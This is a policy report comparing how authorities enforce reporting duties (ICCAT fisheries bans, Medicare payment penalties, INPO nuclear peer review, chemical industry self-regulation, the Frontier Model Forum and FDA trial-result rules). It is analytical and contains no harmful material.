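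ICCAT's ban is more proportionate than a CITES suspension, and it can start sooner. If a government stopped reporting and lost access in January 2024, the missing data under ICCAT's rules would concern fish caught in 2022. Under CITES, the missing data would go back to trade in January 2020, because a country has to miss three reports before the committee acts. This long wait is almost unavoidable because a CITES suspension cuts off all of a country's wildlife trade, which would be hard to defend over one late report. CITES has no comparable smaller restriction for the first or second missing report.

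Both sanctions hurt businesses that did nothing wrong, since governments are responsible for filing the reports. A skipper may have kept a perfect logbook that a ministry never passed on. Under ICCAT's ban, the skipper can still sell other species, but a CITES suspension stops an orchid grower from supplying buyers abroad because officials failed to report the country's trade, including trade in parrots or timber. The grower probably already gave the government the relevant details when applying for an export permit, and can do little more to end the suspension.

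CITES has mostly suspended trade with small or very poor countries, and other members lose little when that trade stops. Its record therefore does not show whether members would stop buying from a major timber exporter that had missed three reports. ICCAT's narrower ban should be easier to apply to an important member because most of that member's fishing could continue.

Access returns quickly in both systems. CITES announced and lifted one suspension on the same day, and ICCAT's secretariat can restore fishing rights without waiting for the next annual meeting. This gives the party a strong reason to file and limits the harm to businesses once it does. But officials under pressure to reopen trade may accept whatever the party files. ICCAT at least has its committee review the decision later, though the committee still checks only whether the data are complete.

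### False zeros and enforcement at sea

ICCAT's penalty for blanks encourages false reports as well as honest ones. A party that wants to conceal a catch does better to enter a zero than to leave the entry blank, because the zero passes the secretariat's check unless another record contradicts it.

Mediterranean fleets under-reported their bluefin tuna catches so heavily between 1998 and 2007 that *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, a study modelling the population, replaced the reported totals for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. Like an earlier ICCAT assessment, it assumed catches of 50,000 tonnes a year up to 2006 and 60,000 in 2007. A penalty for missing data would not have helped, because countries had reported figures that were too low.

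In 2008 an independent panel recommended suspending this fishery until countries could show that they controlled and reported their catches. ICCAT instead lowered the catch limits and built up a system of inspectors, observers and documents that track the fish through farming and trade. Spencer and colleagues describe the fishery as now one of the most heavily monitored in the world, though they found that ICCAT lacked effective monitoring at sea for most other stocks. The estimated spawning stock rose from about 150,000 tonnes in 2005–06 to 585,000 tonnes in 2013, but the lower catch limits presumably account for much of the increase.

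Without independent monitoring, an authority can still compare a party's filings with each other. ICCAT's secretariat used Task I data for 2023 to identify parties that had caught tropical tuna but had not sent the required quarterly reports. This method detects carelessness better than fraud, because a party whose false filings agree with each other will pass.

Comparing filings to different authorities reveals more. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* compares 2019 figures from two Pacific tuna commissions for an area where their territories overlap. The Korean catch in one commission's data was only 40 percent of the catch in the other's. The study attributes the gap to unclear rules about which commission vessels should report to, so the gap does not prove that anyone lied. It also finds that about 70 radar images a week would be enough to monitor half of the world's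 longline fleet. Radar can detect a vessel where a country claims to have none, but it cannot identify the species in the hold.

The retention ban has the same difficulty. CITES can rely on customs officers in other countries to stop a shipment, but ICCAT's ban applies on the open sea, where a vessel's flag state, the same country that failed to report its catch, is mainly responsible for policing it. *Statement by John Henderschedt US Commissioner to the ICCAT* explains that ICCAT has made longliners and purse seiners transmit their positions more often. But a vessel banned from keeping one species can still lawfully fish for others in the same waters, so its position does not show whether the crew threw the banned fish back. Someone has to be on board or inspect the catch when it comes ashore to check that.

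## Cutting payments: Medicare hospitals and nursing homes

ICCAT relies on governments and inspectors to find out whether crews obey its ban. An authority that pays for a service has an easier job, because it can impose a penalty itself by paying less. The US government pays hospitals and nursing homes through Medicare, its health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and through Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes and is funded jointly with the states. Both programmes pay only certified providers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, can terminate a provider that breaks the conditions. A terminated provider may still treat private patients, but it loses one of its main sources of income, so for most providers termination is close to exclusion from the market.

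### Why regulators rarely terminated nursing homes

The Institute of Medicine's *Introduction and Summary* to its government-commissioned 1986 study shows how hard this threat was to use against nursing homes. In 1985 about 15,000 homes took part in the programmes and only about 1,000 did not. Public money helped pay for more than 60 percent of care. Occupancy averaged well over 90 percent in almost every state, and most states restricted the number of beds to hold down Medicaid spending. If a regulator removed a bad home from the programmes, its residents had few other places to go, and many were too frail or confused to look.

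The study concluded that the system seemed unable to make substandard homes improve or to get rid of them. A year later, GAO's *Medicare and Medicaid* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 3,372 of 8,298 skilled nursing facilities, or 41 percent, failed at least one of the requirements most likely to affect residents. Among intermediate care facilities, which provide less nursing, 2,005 of 5,970, or 34 percent, did. Regulators could not credibly threaten to terminate that many homes when the rest were nearly full.

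The Institute of Medicine's *Improving the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (1986) recommended that Congress authorise intermediate sanctions, including fines, bans on new admissions and receivership, which puts an outsider in charge of the home. Congress largely agreed and passed the Nursing Home Reform Law in 1987. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2017), a legal advocacy group, treats the report as the law's legislative history. The law's intermediate sanctions include fines, monitors, temporary management and denial of payment for new admissions (Center for Medicare Advocacy, 2025). Regulators can also impose a directed plan of correction, which sets out what the home has to fix and by when.

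Denying a nursing home payment for new admissions works much like the tuna ban. The home keeps its current residents and the income they bring, but Medicare and Medicaid will not pay for anyone new. The loss starts small and grows as residents leave and their beds stay empty. Temporary management replaces the people running the home, so it also avoids moving residents.

The new sanctions did not solve the problem of enforcement. The main rules for applying them date only from November 1994, according to *Enforcement of Compliance for Long-Term Care Facilities with Deficiencies* (1994) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (1999) found that inspectors still cited a quarter of all homes for faults that had harmed residents or could cause death or serious injury, and that repeated breaches had few consequences. A 2007 GAO report, also titled *Nursing Homes*,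 described homes that cycled in and out of compliance, and "immediate" sanctions that often were not immediate.

These audits covered quality of care, which is harder to judge than whether a form has arrived. An inspector has to visit the home, decide how serious a fault is and defend that decision if the home objects. There is less to dispute when data are missing, so one might expect the same agency to enforce a reporting duty more consistently.

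### A small cut for missing hospital data

In 2003 CMS and hospital groups launched a voluntary programme to publish data on hospital quality. It covered ten measures for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, such as how often heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival. Tom Scully, who headed CMS, said he was "extremely disappointed" by how few hospitals took part and threatened to make reporting compulsory, according to AAPC, which publishes news on medical billing.

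Congress instead chose a financial penalty, in a Medicare law passed that year. Medicare normally raises its hospital payment rates every year to cover rising costs. CMS's *Reporting Hospital Quality Data for Annual Payment Update* (2004) explains that a hospital that did not submit data on all ten measures would receive an increase 0.4 percentage points smaller. A hospital with $50 million a year in affected payments would lose about $200,000.

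In May 2004, six weeks before the first deadline, CMS (2004) counted 1,952 hospitals that would publish data on at least one measure, but only 227 that would publish all ten. It estimated that about a quarter of the hospitals covered by the law had already shown they could meet its terms. In September, CMS (2004) announced that 3,839 of 3,906 eligible hospitals, or 98.3 percent, had met the requirements. The law was already in force in May, so the May counts may include some hospitals that joined to avoid the payment cut.

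This was an unusually large response to a small penalty, but most of the hospitals already had the data. GAO's *Hospital Quality Data* (2006) reports that about 82 percent of Medicare hospitals were accredited by a private body and had been sending it data on the same measures since 2002. About 80 percent used outside firms to submit their data to CMS, and these firms were typically collecting the same data for the accreditor. Of the 3,839 hospitals, 150 qualified just by certifying that they had no eligible patients. For most hospitals, the gain from withholding (G in the earlier inequality) was therefore close to zero, apart from avoiding any embarrassment over their results, so even a weak sanction could outweigh it.

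Data that hospitals have to collect from scratch may be harder to obtain. In a more recent CMS scheme, hospitals gather patients' own assessments of their hip and knee replacements. *Low participation in voluntary period for patient-reported outcome performance measures* found that only 101 of 2,920 hospitals submitted any in the first half of 2023, before reporting became compulsory. The comparison does not show how large a payment cut would be needed, but it suggests that the success of 2004 depended partly on how easily hospitals could supply the data.

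Congress later changed the penalty twice. CMS's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* gives the history:

| Law | Cut for failing to report |
|---|---|
| Medicare Modernization Act, 2003 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Deficit Reduction Act, 2005 | 2.0 percentage points |
| Recovery Act of 2009 and Affordable Care Act of 2010 | One quarter of the annual increase, from fiscal year 2015 |

Making the penalty five times as large did not visibly raise participation. HHS, the federal health department, put successful participation at nearly 95 percent in fiscal year 2007, which was below the 2004 figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CMS began checking accuracy between the two years. Participation also had little room to rise.

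The current formula, which CMS (2026) still lists, cuts a quarter of the basic payment increase. This is usually less than the 2.0 percentage points cut under the old formula. For fiscal year 2026, WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief*, a hospital association's summary, gives a basic increase of 3.3 percent, which makes the cut about 0.8 points. The cut would exceed 2.0 points only if the increase were above 8 percent.

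The payment cut also stays the same no matter how often a hospital fails to meet the requirements. Missing them one year does not affect its chance of a full increase the next, so a hospital that would rather keep its data private can treat the cut as a yearly fee. This has mattered little while nearly all hospitals report, but it would be a serious weakness if the hospitals that didn't report were the ones with the worst results.

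### A fine that grows each week

In 2020 CMS tried a different design for nursing homes, which had to send COVID-19 data every week to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. A home that missed a report faced a fine of at least $1,000, and each further failure cost $500 more than the previous one, as the law firm Hall Render (2020) explained to its clients. This is a *continuing penalty*, a charge that grows for each day or week a breach lasts, and a regulator could charge an AI developer daily on the same principle. Four missed weeks would cost a home $7,000:

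| Missed week | Fine | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Second | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Third | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| Fourth | $2,500 | $7,000 |

The fine for the nth missed week is 1,000 + 500(n − 1) dollars, and the total after n weeks is 1,000n + 250n(n − 1). The rule, eCFR's *Civil Money Penalties imposed for failure to comply with 42 CFR 483.80(g)(1)* (2020), caps each fine at the maximum for a lower category of daily nursing home penalties. CMS's *LTC-HHA-CLIA Calculation* (2021) gives that maximum as $6,695 in 2020, before an adjustment for inflation to $6,774. At the 2020 amounts, a home would reach the cap in its thirteenth missed week, after $45,000 in fines, and the weekly fine would then stop rising.

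A week of compliance does not reset the fine to $1,000. In a CMS official's example reported by AAPC, a home with two earlier failures reports in week six and then misses week seven. Its next fine is $2,000, which brings its total to $4,500. If the fine had reset each time, a home could have reported every other week and never paid more than $1,000 for a missed report.

CMS checked for reports every week and did not require homes that missed one to submit a plan of correction, a step that other breaches often involve. This made the fine easy to administer, but homes could contest it. In *Redbanks Colonial Terrace* (2021), a case before the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, a nursing home challenged fines of $1,000 and $1,500 for two consecutive weeks in March and April 2021. An administrative judge upheld both fines that December, more than eight months after the missed reports.

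Orlando Medical News' *CMS Enforcement Action Against Nursing Homes Triples compared to last year* reports CMS's announcement that it had fined more than 3,400 nursing homes a total of over $15 million during the emergency, an average of about $4,400 each. The total combines fines for missing COVID-19 reports with fines for poor infection control, so it does not show how much homes paid for withholding data. The figures suggest that CMS was willing to fine many homes, but they are weaker evidence that the fines improved reporting.

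The flat amounts are also a weakness, because a small home that cannot get the software to work pays the same as a large chain's home that ignores the duty to report. The growing fine gives the small home a reason to ask for help quickly, but even the maximum fine may cost the chain less than a few hours of legal advice.

### Fourteen weeks of letters

CMS took another approach with hospitals. In September 2020 it made COVID-19 reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid. Most hospitals had to report daily on matters such as free beds, ventilators and patients with the disease. In October, CMS (2020) set out what would happen to those that did not. CMS's *Hospital Mandatory COVID-19 Reporting Enforcement Workflow* gives the dates for a hospital that was already failing to report:

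| Date in 2020 | Step | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | First notice | Three weeks |
| 28 October | Second notice, warning of enforcement | Three weeks |
| 18 November | First enforcement letter | One week |
| 25 November | Second enforcement letter | One week |
| 2 December | Third enforcement letter | One week |
| 9 December | Final letter, with notice of termination | 30 days |

By CMS's count, termination from Medicare would come about 14 weeks after the first notice. A hospital could stop the process by starting to report, or by proving, within 72 hours of a notice, that it had complied. If the hospital agreed on a reporting plan with the health department's data team, CMS would suspend enforcement for 30 days. A terminated hospital could appeal or apply to rejoin. State Medicaid agencies would also have to exclude terminated hospitals.

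The six steps before termination are all letters. None costs the hospital money or takes away part of its access to Medicare, so there is no intermediate sanction. The procedure gives a willing hospital plenty of time to fix its systems, but with an unwilling one it only postpones the point at which CMS must decide whether to terminate a hospital during a pandemic. The final deadline fell in January 2021, when many hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients and terminating one over missing data would have been very hard to defend.

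In the American Hospital Association's *CMS Releases Interpretative Guidance on Mandatory COVID-19 Data Reporting for Hospitals* (2020), its president, Rick Pollack, criticised tying data reporting to Medicare participation as too heavy-handed. He had a point, because the same sequence applied to a hospital that sent nothing and to one that regularly left out some required fields. HFMA's *Hospitals to lose Medicare, Medicaid access in 14 weeks* (2020), from an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that 86 percent of hospitals were already sending at least some of the data daily when the letters began. Many of them were probably still sending incomplete data rather than refusing to report.

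CMS also treated repeated failures by hospitals more gently than those by nursing homes. If it withdrew an enforcement action because a hospital had complied, a later lapse would start a new one. From 18 November new cases would skip the first two notices, but a hospital close to termination could still back away from it by reporting for a while.

### When the reports are wrong

Payment sanctions succeeded most clearly in the hospital programme, where almost every hospital filed data, but the programme did much less to establish whether the data were right. CMS did not make payment depend on accuracy for fiscal year 2005. It did for 2006, when a contractor compared each hospital's data with the medical records of five patients a quarter, and hospitals needed 80 percent agreement to pass. About 90 percent of hospitals passed in the first two quarters that GAO examined. But for between a quarter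 and a third of hospitals, five patients were too few to tell with statistical confidence whether the hospital's data met the 80 percent standard.

The contractor also chose its five patients from those the hospital had submitted, so it could not find patients the hospital had left out. To look for omissions, CMS compared submissions with hospitals' Medicare bills. For 2005 it told hospitals how many cases it expected, but a hospital with fewer could keep its full increase by sending a letter from its chief executive. For 2006 it withheld the full increase from 110 hospitals that had billed for patients with the relevant conditions but submitted no cases in a quarter. A hospital that submitted one case and left out the rest would have passed this test. Auditors recommended that hospitals certify their data as complete, and CMS agreed to improve its checks.

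The evidence from nursing homes is stronger because researchers could compare the homes' reports with someone else's records. To take part in Medicare and Medicaid, homes must assess every resident at least once every 92 days and send the results to CMS. One question is about falls that caused a major injury, such as a broken bone. CMS uses the answers for long-stay residents to calculate the safety ratings it publishes for each home, so a home that reports more falls can get a worse rating.

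Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, compared these reports with the claims hospitals file with Medicare for payment. They searched claims from January 2011 to September 2015 for nursing home residents admitted to hospital after a fall with a major injury. They kept only residents whose home had recorded sending them to hospital and who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so that there was little doubt about who should have reported the fall. They then checked whether the home had reported the fall when the resident left for hospital.

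This left 150,828 falls, of which homes had reported only 57.5 percent. The reporting rate was 62.9 percent for long-stay residents and 47.2 percent for short-stay residents. Homes reported 59.0 percent of falls by white residents but only 46.4 percent of those by nonwhite residents, so the data would also understate racial differences in safety.

The ratings did not reliably show which homes were safer, though they could still have done so if every home had left out a similar share of its falls. The correlation between a home's fall rate in the hospital claims and its published rate was 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Among the fifth of homes with the highest fall rates in the claims, 75 percent had four or five stars for quality.

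Some of the omissions may have been honest mistakes. A home might not know how serious an injury is until the hospital has examined it, though homes have 14 days to submit the form and can correct it later. Hospital claims can contain errors, and a few residents may have fallen in the hospital. But homes reported 94.3 percent of the falls that residents had suffered in the month before moving in, even though they had to learn about those falls from relatives and medical records. The homes could not be blamed for those falls. Sanghavi and colleagues note that different procedures at admission and discharge could explain why homes reported them more often than falls in their own care, but so could a reluctance to report falls for which the home might be responsible.

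Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found almost the same rate of under-reporting as the earlier study. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls investigators had identified. A consumer who chose a home for its low fall rate could therefore be choosing one that often fails to report falls. CMS accepted the inspector general's recommendation to make the data complete and accurate, but has not yet carried it out.

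CMS needs a way to find false reports. As with the under-reported bluefin tuna catches, a larger penalty for missing reports would not help. Hospital claims are useful because hospitals write them to get paid by Medicare for treating injuries such as broken hips, and have no reason to protect a nursing home's rating. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest using claims to supplement or replace the homes' own reports, and to select homes for audit. This would cost little, since Medicare already has the claims, but it would work only for injuries serious enough to put a resident in hospital. For less serious falls, CMS would still depend mostly on what the home chose to report.

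## Pressure from peers and insurers: nuclear operators and AI companies

Medicare can cut a provider's pay because it is the customer, but an industry association doesn't have that power over its members. American nuclear operators still built a private body that inspects and rates its members and alerts a public regulator to serious problems. AI companies now share safety information through a body of their own, but it has far less power to put pressure on its members.

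### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. Two months later, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives this history in its report on the 2010 spill because it thought the oil industry might copy INPO.

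Nuclear operators united to protect themselves from the unsafe companies among them, according to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Before the Three Mile Island accident, each company had kept largely to itself. Afterwards, they could see that one badly run plant endangered all the others' businesses.

INPO's president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. At the time of the oil spill, INPO had about 400 staff and an annual budget of about $100 million, paid by the operators. Every two years it sent about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for two weeks. Some of them were permanent inspectors, and others were on loan from rival plants.

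If a team learns something useful to other plants, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant it came from. INPO also expects operators to study what went wrong elsewhere. In 1986, for example, INPO's president complained to one company that its staff had mishandled a reactor's control rods and had not been trained on similar events at other plants. Leaving out the plant's name makes it easier to admit a mistake, while the inspections make mistakes harder to hide.

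### Ratings, peers and premiums

INPO rates every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out all the ratings. The National Commission describes the results as they stood around 2010:

| Rating | Share of sites | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 percent | Congratulations at a dinner for the whole conference, and lower insurance premiums |
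| 2 | 40 to 50 percent | No mention at the dinner |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15 percent | With a 4, the chief executive has to explain the rating to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

The only outsider that sees INPO's ratings is the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL covers plant damage, decontamination costs and losses when a plant stops producing power, and it considers the ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that leaves INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will arrange equally good oversight. No operator had ever left, and the National Commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of one that did. INPO therefore does not need to threaten expulsion, since losing membership would put an operator's insurance in doubt.

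If a company does not respond, INPO's president can write to its board, and INPO also tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, told the National Commission in August 2010 that INPO had persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

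Ellis also said that American reactors had increased their output from about 63 percent of capacity in the 1980s to about 91 percent, and that automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven per reactor a year to none at the average reactor. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to these improvements, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

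### Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous case involved Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out its history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. The letter is in the NRC's files because the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it with a covering letter.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than usual. Pate then wrote that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave it the lowest rating, 5. He found the managers defensive, so he sent a special letter, met the two top executives privately and had a small team check on progress. The NRC was also pressing the company, and in June 1986 it announced a $200,000 penalty over operators' errors. That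 October, INPO inspected the plant again and raised its rating to 4.

INPO had missed the worst of the plant's problems. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room crews more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' conduct, then went to the NRC when that achieved nothing. Stello (1988) explains in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that NRC investigators checked the information before the agency ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says it ordered the shutdown because operators were inattentive and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem.

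Pate's letter attributes the shutdown order to reports of operators sleeping on shift, so it does not support the National Commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. A rating of 5 did not lead to a shutdown in those days either, since the plant ran for almost 15 months after receiving one.

The company now needed the NRC's approval to restart. At its request, INPO set up a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that the panel had not properly reviewed. Three weeks later, Pate told the board committee that the company had not changed its basic approach to running nuclear plants. INPO inspected Peach Bottom again in September, found many of the old problems and returned it to the lowest rating.

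The company was also withholding information from INPO. Late in 1987, INPO heard that the misconduct was worse than managers had admitted and asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation. The company refused. Pate telephoned a senior executive and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. After a long conversation, the executive agreed to let one INPO manager read the records at the company's headquarters.

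The manager found about seven inches of paper, mostly interviews. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or had rubber band fights. INPO could not answer the refusal with a fine or a formal deadline. It gained access because Pate kept arguing, and he probably would not have succeeded if the plant had still been running.

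In his January letter, Pate told the board committee that staff at the plant had lost their jobs or faced other measures, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. The letter became public, and Austin resigned on 3 February. By September the company also had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988).

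### What depended on the regulator

Several of these steps would not have worked without the NRC. Only the NRC could order the plant to close. After the company ignored the General Electric engineers, they took their complaint to the NRC, which had investigators to check their claims and the power to act on them. INPO's later criticism also got much of its force from the NRC, because the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant and couldn't easily dismiss experts the NRC trusted.

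INPO found the problems early and without help, and recognised that they came from head office while the company was still blaming the plant's operators. But over more than two years of private pressure before the shutdown, the rating improved only from 5 to 4, and the NRC may have been responsible for part of that improvement.

INPO's letter probably hastened the executives' departure. They had stayed in their jobs for ten months after the NRC's order, and Austin resigned less than a month after Pate wrote to the board. The company had already begun looking outside for someone to lead its nuclear business, so changes were coming anyway, but the NRC had not yet removed any top executives.

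The effect of the insurance sanction is harder to see. Since November 1984, NEIL had required the company to let INPO send NEIL every inspection report, so NEIL should have known about the lowest rating in 1986. Pate's letter mentions no premium increase or threat to cancel the company's cover.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

The chemical industry also tried to police itself after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry launched the Responsible Care programme in Canada the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted it in 1989. Polls had shown that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the companies had a shared reputation to protect, much as the nuclear operators did.

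In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied whether the programme worked. Members had to follow six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not say how much a company should cut its pollution. Each company assessed itself every year and submitted the results with its chief executive's signature, and no outside check was required. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Under its policy, the CMA could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

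King and Lenox measured performance using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

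They then compared each facility with others of its kind:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size, in that sector and year

A facility with a positive figure was dirtier than expected. King and Lenox averaged these figures across each company's facilities and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

They found that companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This is consistent with some companies joining for the reputation and then relaxing, since outsiders could not easily tell them from members that were making an effort.

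The evidence that members did worse is not very strong, however. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than other companies. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in this period, so a trade association could have pointed to a large improvement that its programme had done little to cause.

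King and Lenox contrast this with Rees's account of INPO. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC backed INPO as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose sanctions. With only two programmes to compare, they cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of the other differences.

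The study was also possible only because the law required factories to report their emissions. With only the companies' self-assessments, nobody could have shown that members did no better than non-members.

The industry later replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a federal report he cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

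### What AI companies share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

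- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or operate autonomously.

The agreement allows members to use shared information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they may use it to improve their own safeguards or tests, but not to build a better product. This should make companies more willing to share, because their rivals gain less from the information.

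The public description is much vaguer about what a member has to contribute. The brief does not name a penalty for withholding information or anyone who checks whether members have shared what they know. It also does not say whether a company that discovers a dangerous capability has to share its full test results and methods, or only a warning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, also found that the details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear.

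The Forum says that the first year's sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures or examples. The claim may well be true, since a company benefits from learning about a jailbreak before it affects its own model. But such improvements would not show that members share information that would embarrass them. As with treaties that require little of governments, a high level of cooperation may mean only that companies are sharing information they lose little by disclosing.

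### How far the comparison with nuclear operators holds

AI companies have some shared reputation to protect, because a serious accident with one company's model could bring strict new laws for all of them. But they also compete on reputation. Customers who no longer trust one model can switch to another, so a company may gain from a rival's incident. Nuclear operators had less to gain from each other's incidents because regulation limited competition.

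Rivalry also makes companies more reluctant to disclose information. News about a capability of concern may reveal to competitors how far a company's research has advanced. A senior regulator raised a similar worry about oil drilling with the National Commission, warning that companies might not want each other's inspectors to see their technology. The Forum's limits on use help, but a company cannot forget what it has learned about a rival, and proving that the knowledge influenced a business decision would be difficult.

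A group of six AI companies should find it easier to agree on rules and notice when one member contributes little, but its reports are harder to anonymize. When INPO removes a plant's name, the report could have come from any of dozens of sites, whereas a description of an unusual capability in a new AI model might immediately identify its developer. In such a small group, expelling a large developer would also hurt the remaining members, because they would lose access to everything it knows.

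AI companies can also stay out of the Forum. xAI, a frontier developer, is not a member, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that it systematically shares incident data with industry partners. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have had to explain its decision to its insurer, but the Forum's brief does not mention insurers.

NEIL would be hard to copy exactly. It covers an operator's own plant, and a reactor accident is likely to destroy a very expensive reactor, so NEIL has good reason to care about safety. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer's own property is unharmed, so an insurer would have the same interest in preventing such attacks only if it covered the developer's liability to the victims. The insurer would also need ratings it could trust, and the Forum does not publicly describe any ratings that compare its members.

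King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts how far companies in a trade association can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The obvious penalty for an AI company that withholds information is to stop sharing with it, but if five competitors did this to a sixth, the sixth could accuse them of a boycott. The Forum says it designed its arrangements to comply with antitrust law, but has not explained whether they allow such a penalty. INPO mostly avoided imposing penalties itself, since NEIL set the premiums and the NRC closed the plant.

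The Forum's brief also recommends keeping information sharing separate from reporting to governments. The Forum argues that companies will share less with each other about a problem if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report it. It wants companies to share near misses and early warnings voluntarily, and formal reports to cover more serious events, such as those that some American state laws now require developers to report.

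That is a reasonable concern, and INPO also keeps most of what it learns confidential. But INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and the Forum has published no similar rule. If one member told the others about a dangerous failure but did not report it to the authorities, the others would apparently be free to say nothing.

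## Penalties seldom used: clinical trial results

INPO had few sanctions of its own and relied on a federal regulator that was willing to shut down a plant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, can fine researchers thousands of dollars a day for withholding clinical trial results, but by July 2026 it had never done so.

### What sponsors have to post

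A company can gain a lot by hiding a failed trial, because doctors who see only the successful trials will think the drug works better than it does. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project.

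In 2007 Congress required sponsors, the companies, universities and others responsible for trials, to register certain trials and post a summary of their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. A more detailed rule took effect in January 2017. The FDA (2024) set out the deadlines in a reply to the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which had petitioned it to enforce the law. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and usually submit results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers last measure the trial's main outcomes.

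The law covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs or devices if the trial has a link to the United States, such as a study site there. It excludes phase 1 drug trials (early tests, mostly of safety), small feasibility studies of devices and studies that only observe patients. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (Gottfried, 2026) lists what sponsors must submit, including the main and secondary outcomes and any adverse events. Publishing a journal article does not satisfy this requirement.

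Sponsors with good cause can get more time to post results. For certain trials, they can also obtain a certificate that delays the deadline by up to two years, as the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains. The institute, a research group at Oxford University, tracks overdue results on a website. If a trial ended before the 2017 rule took effect and the FDA never approved the product, the sponsor does not have to post results.

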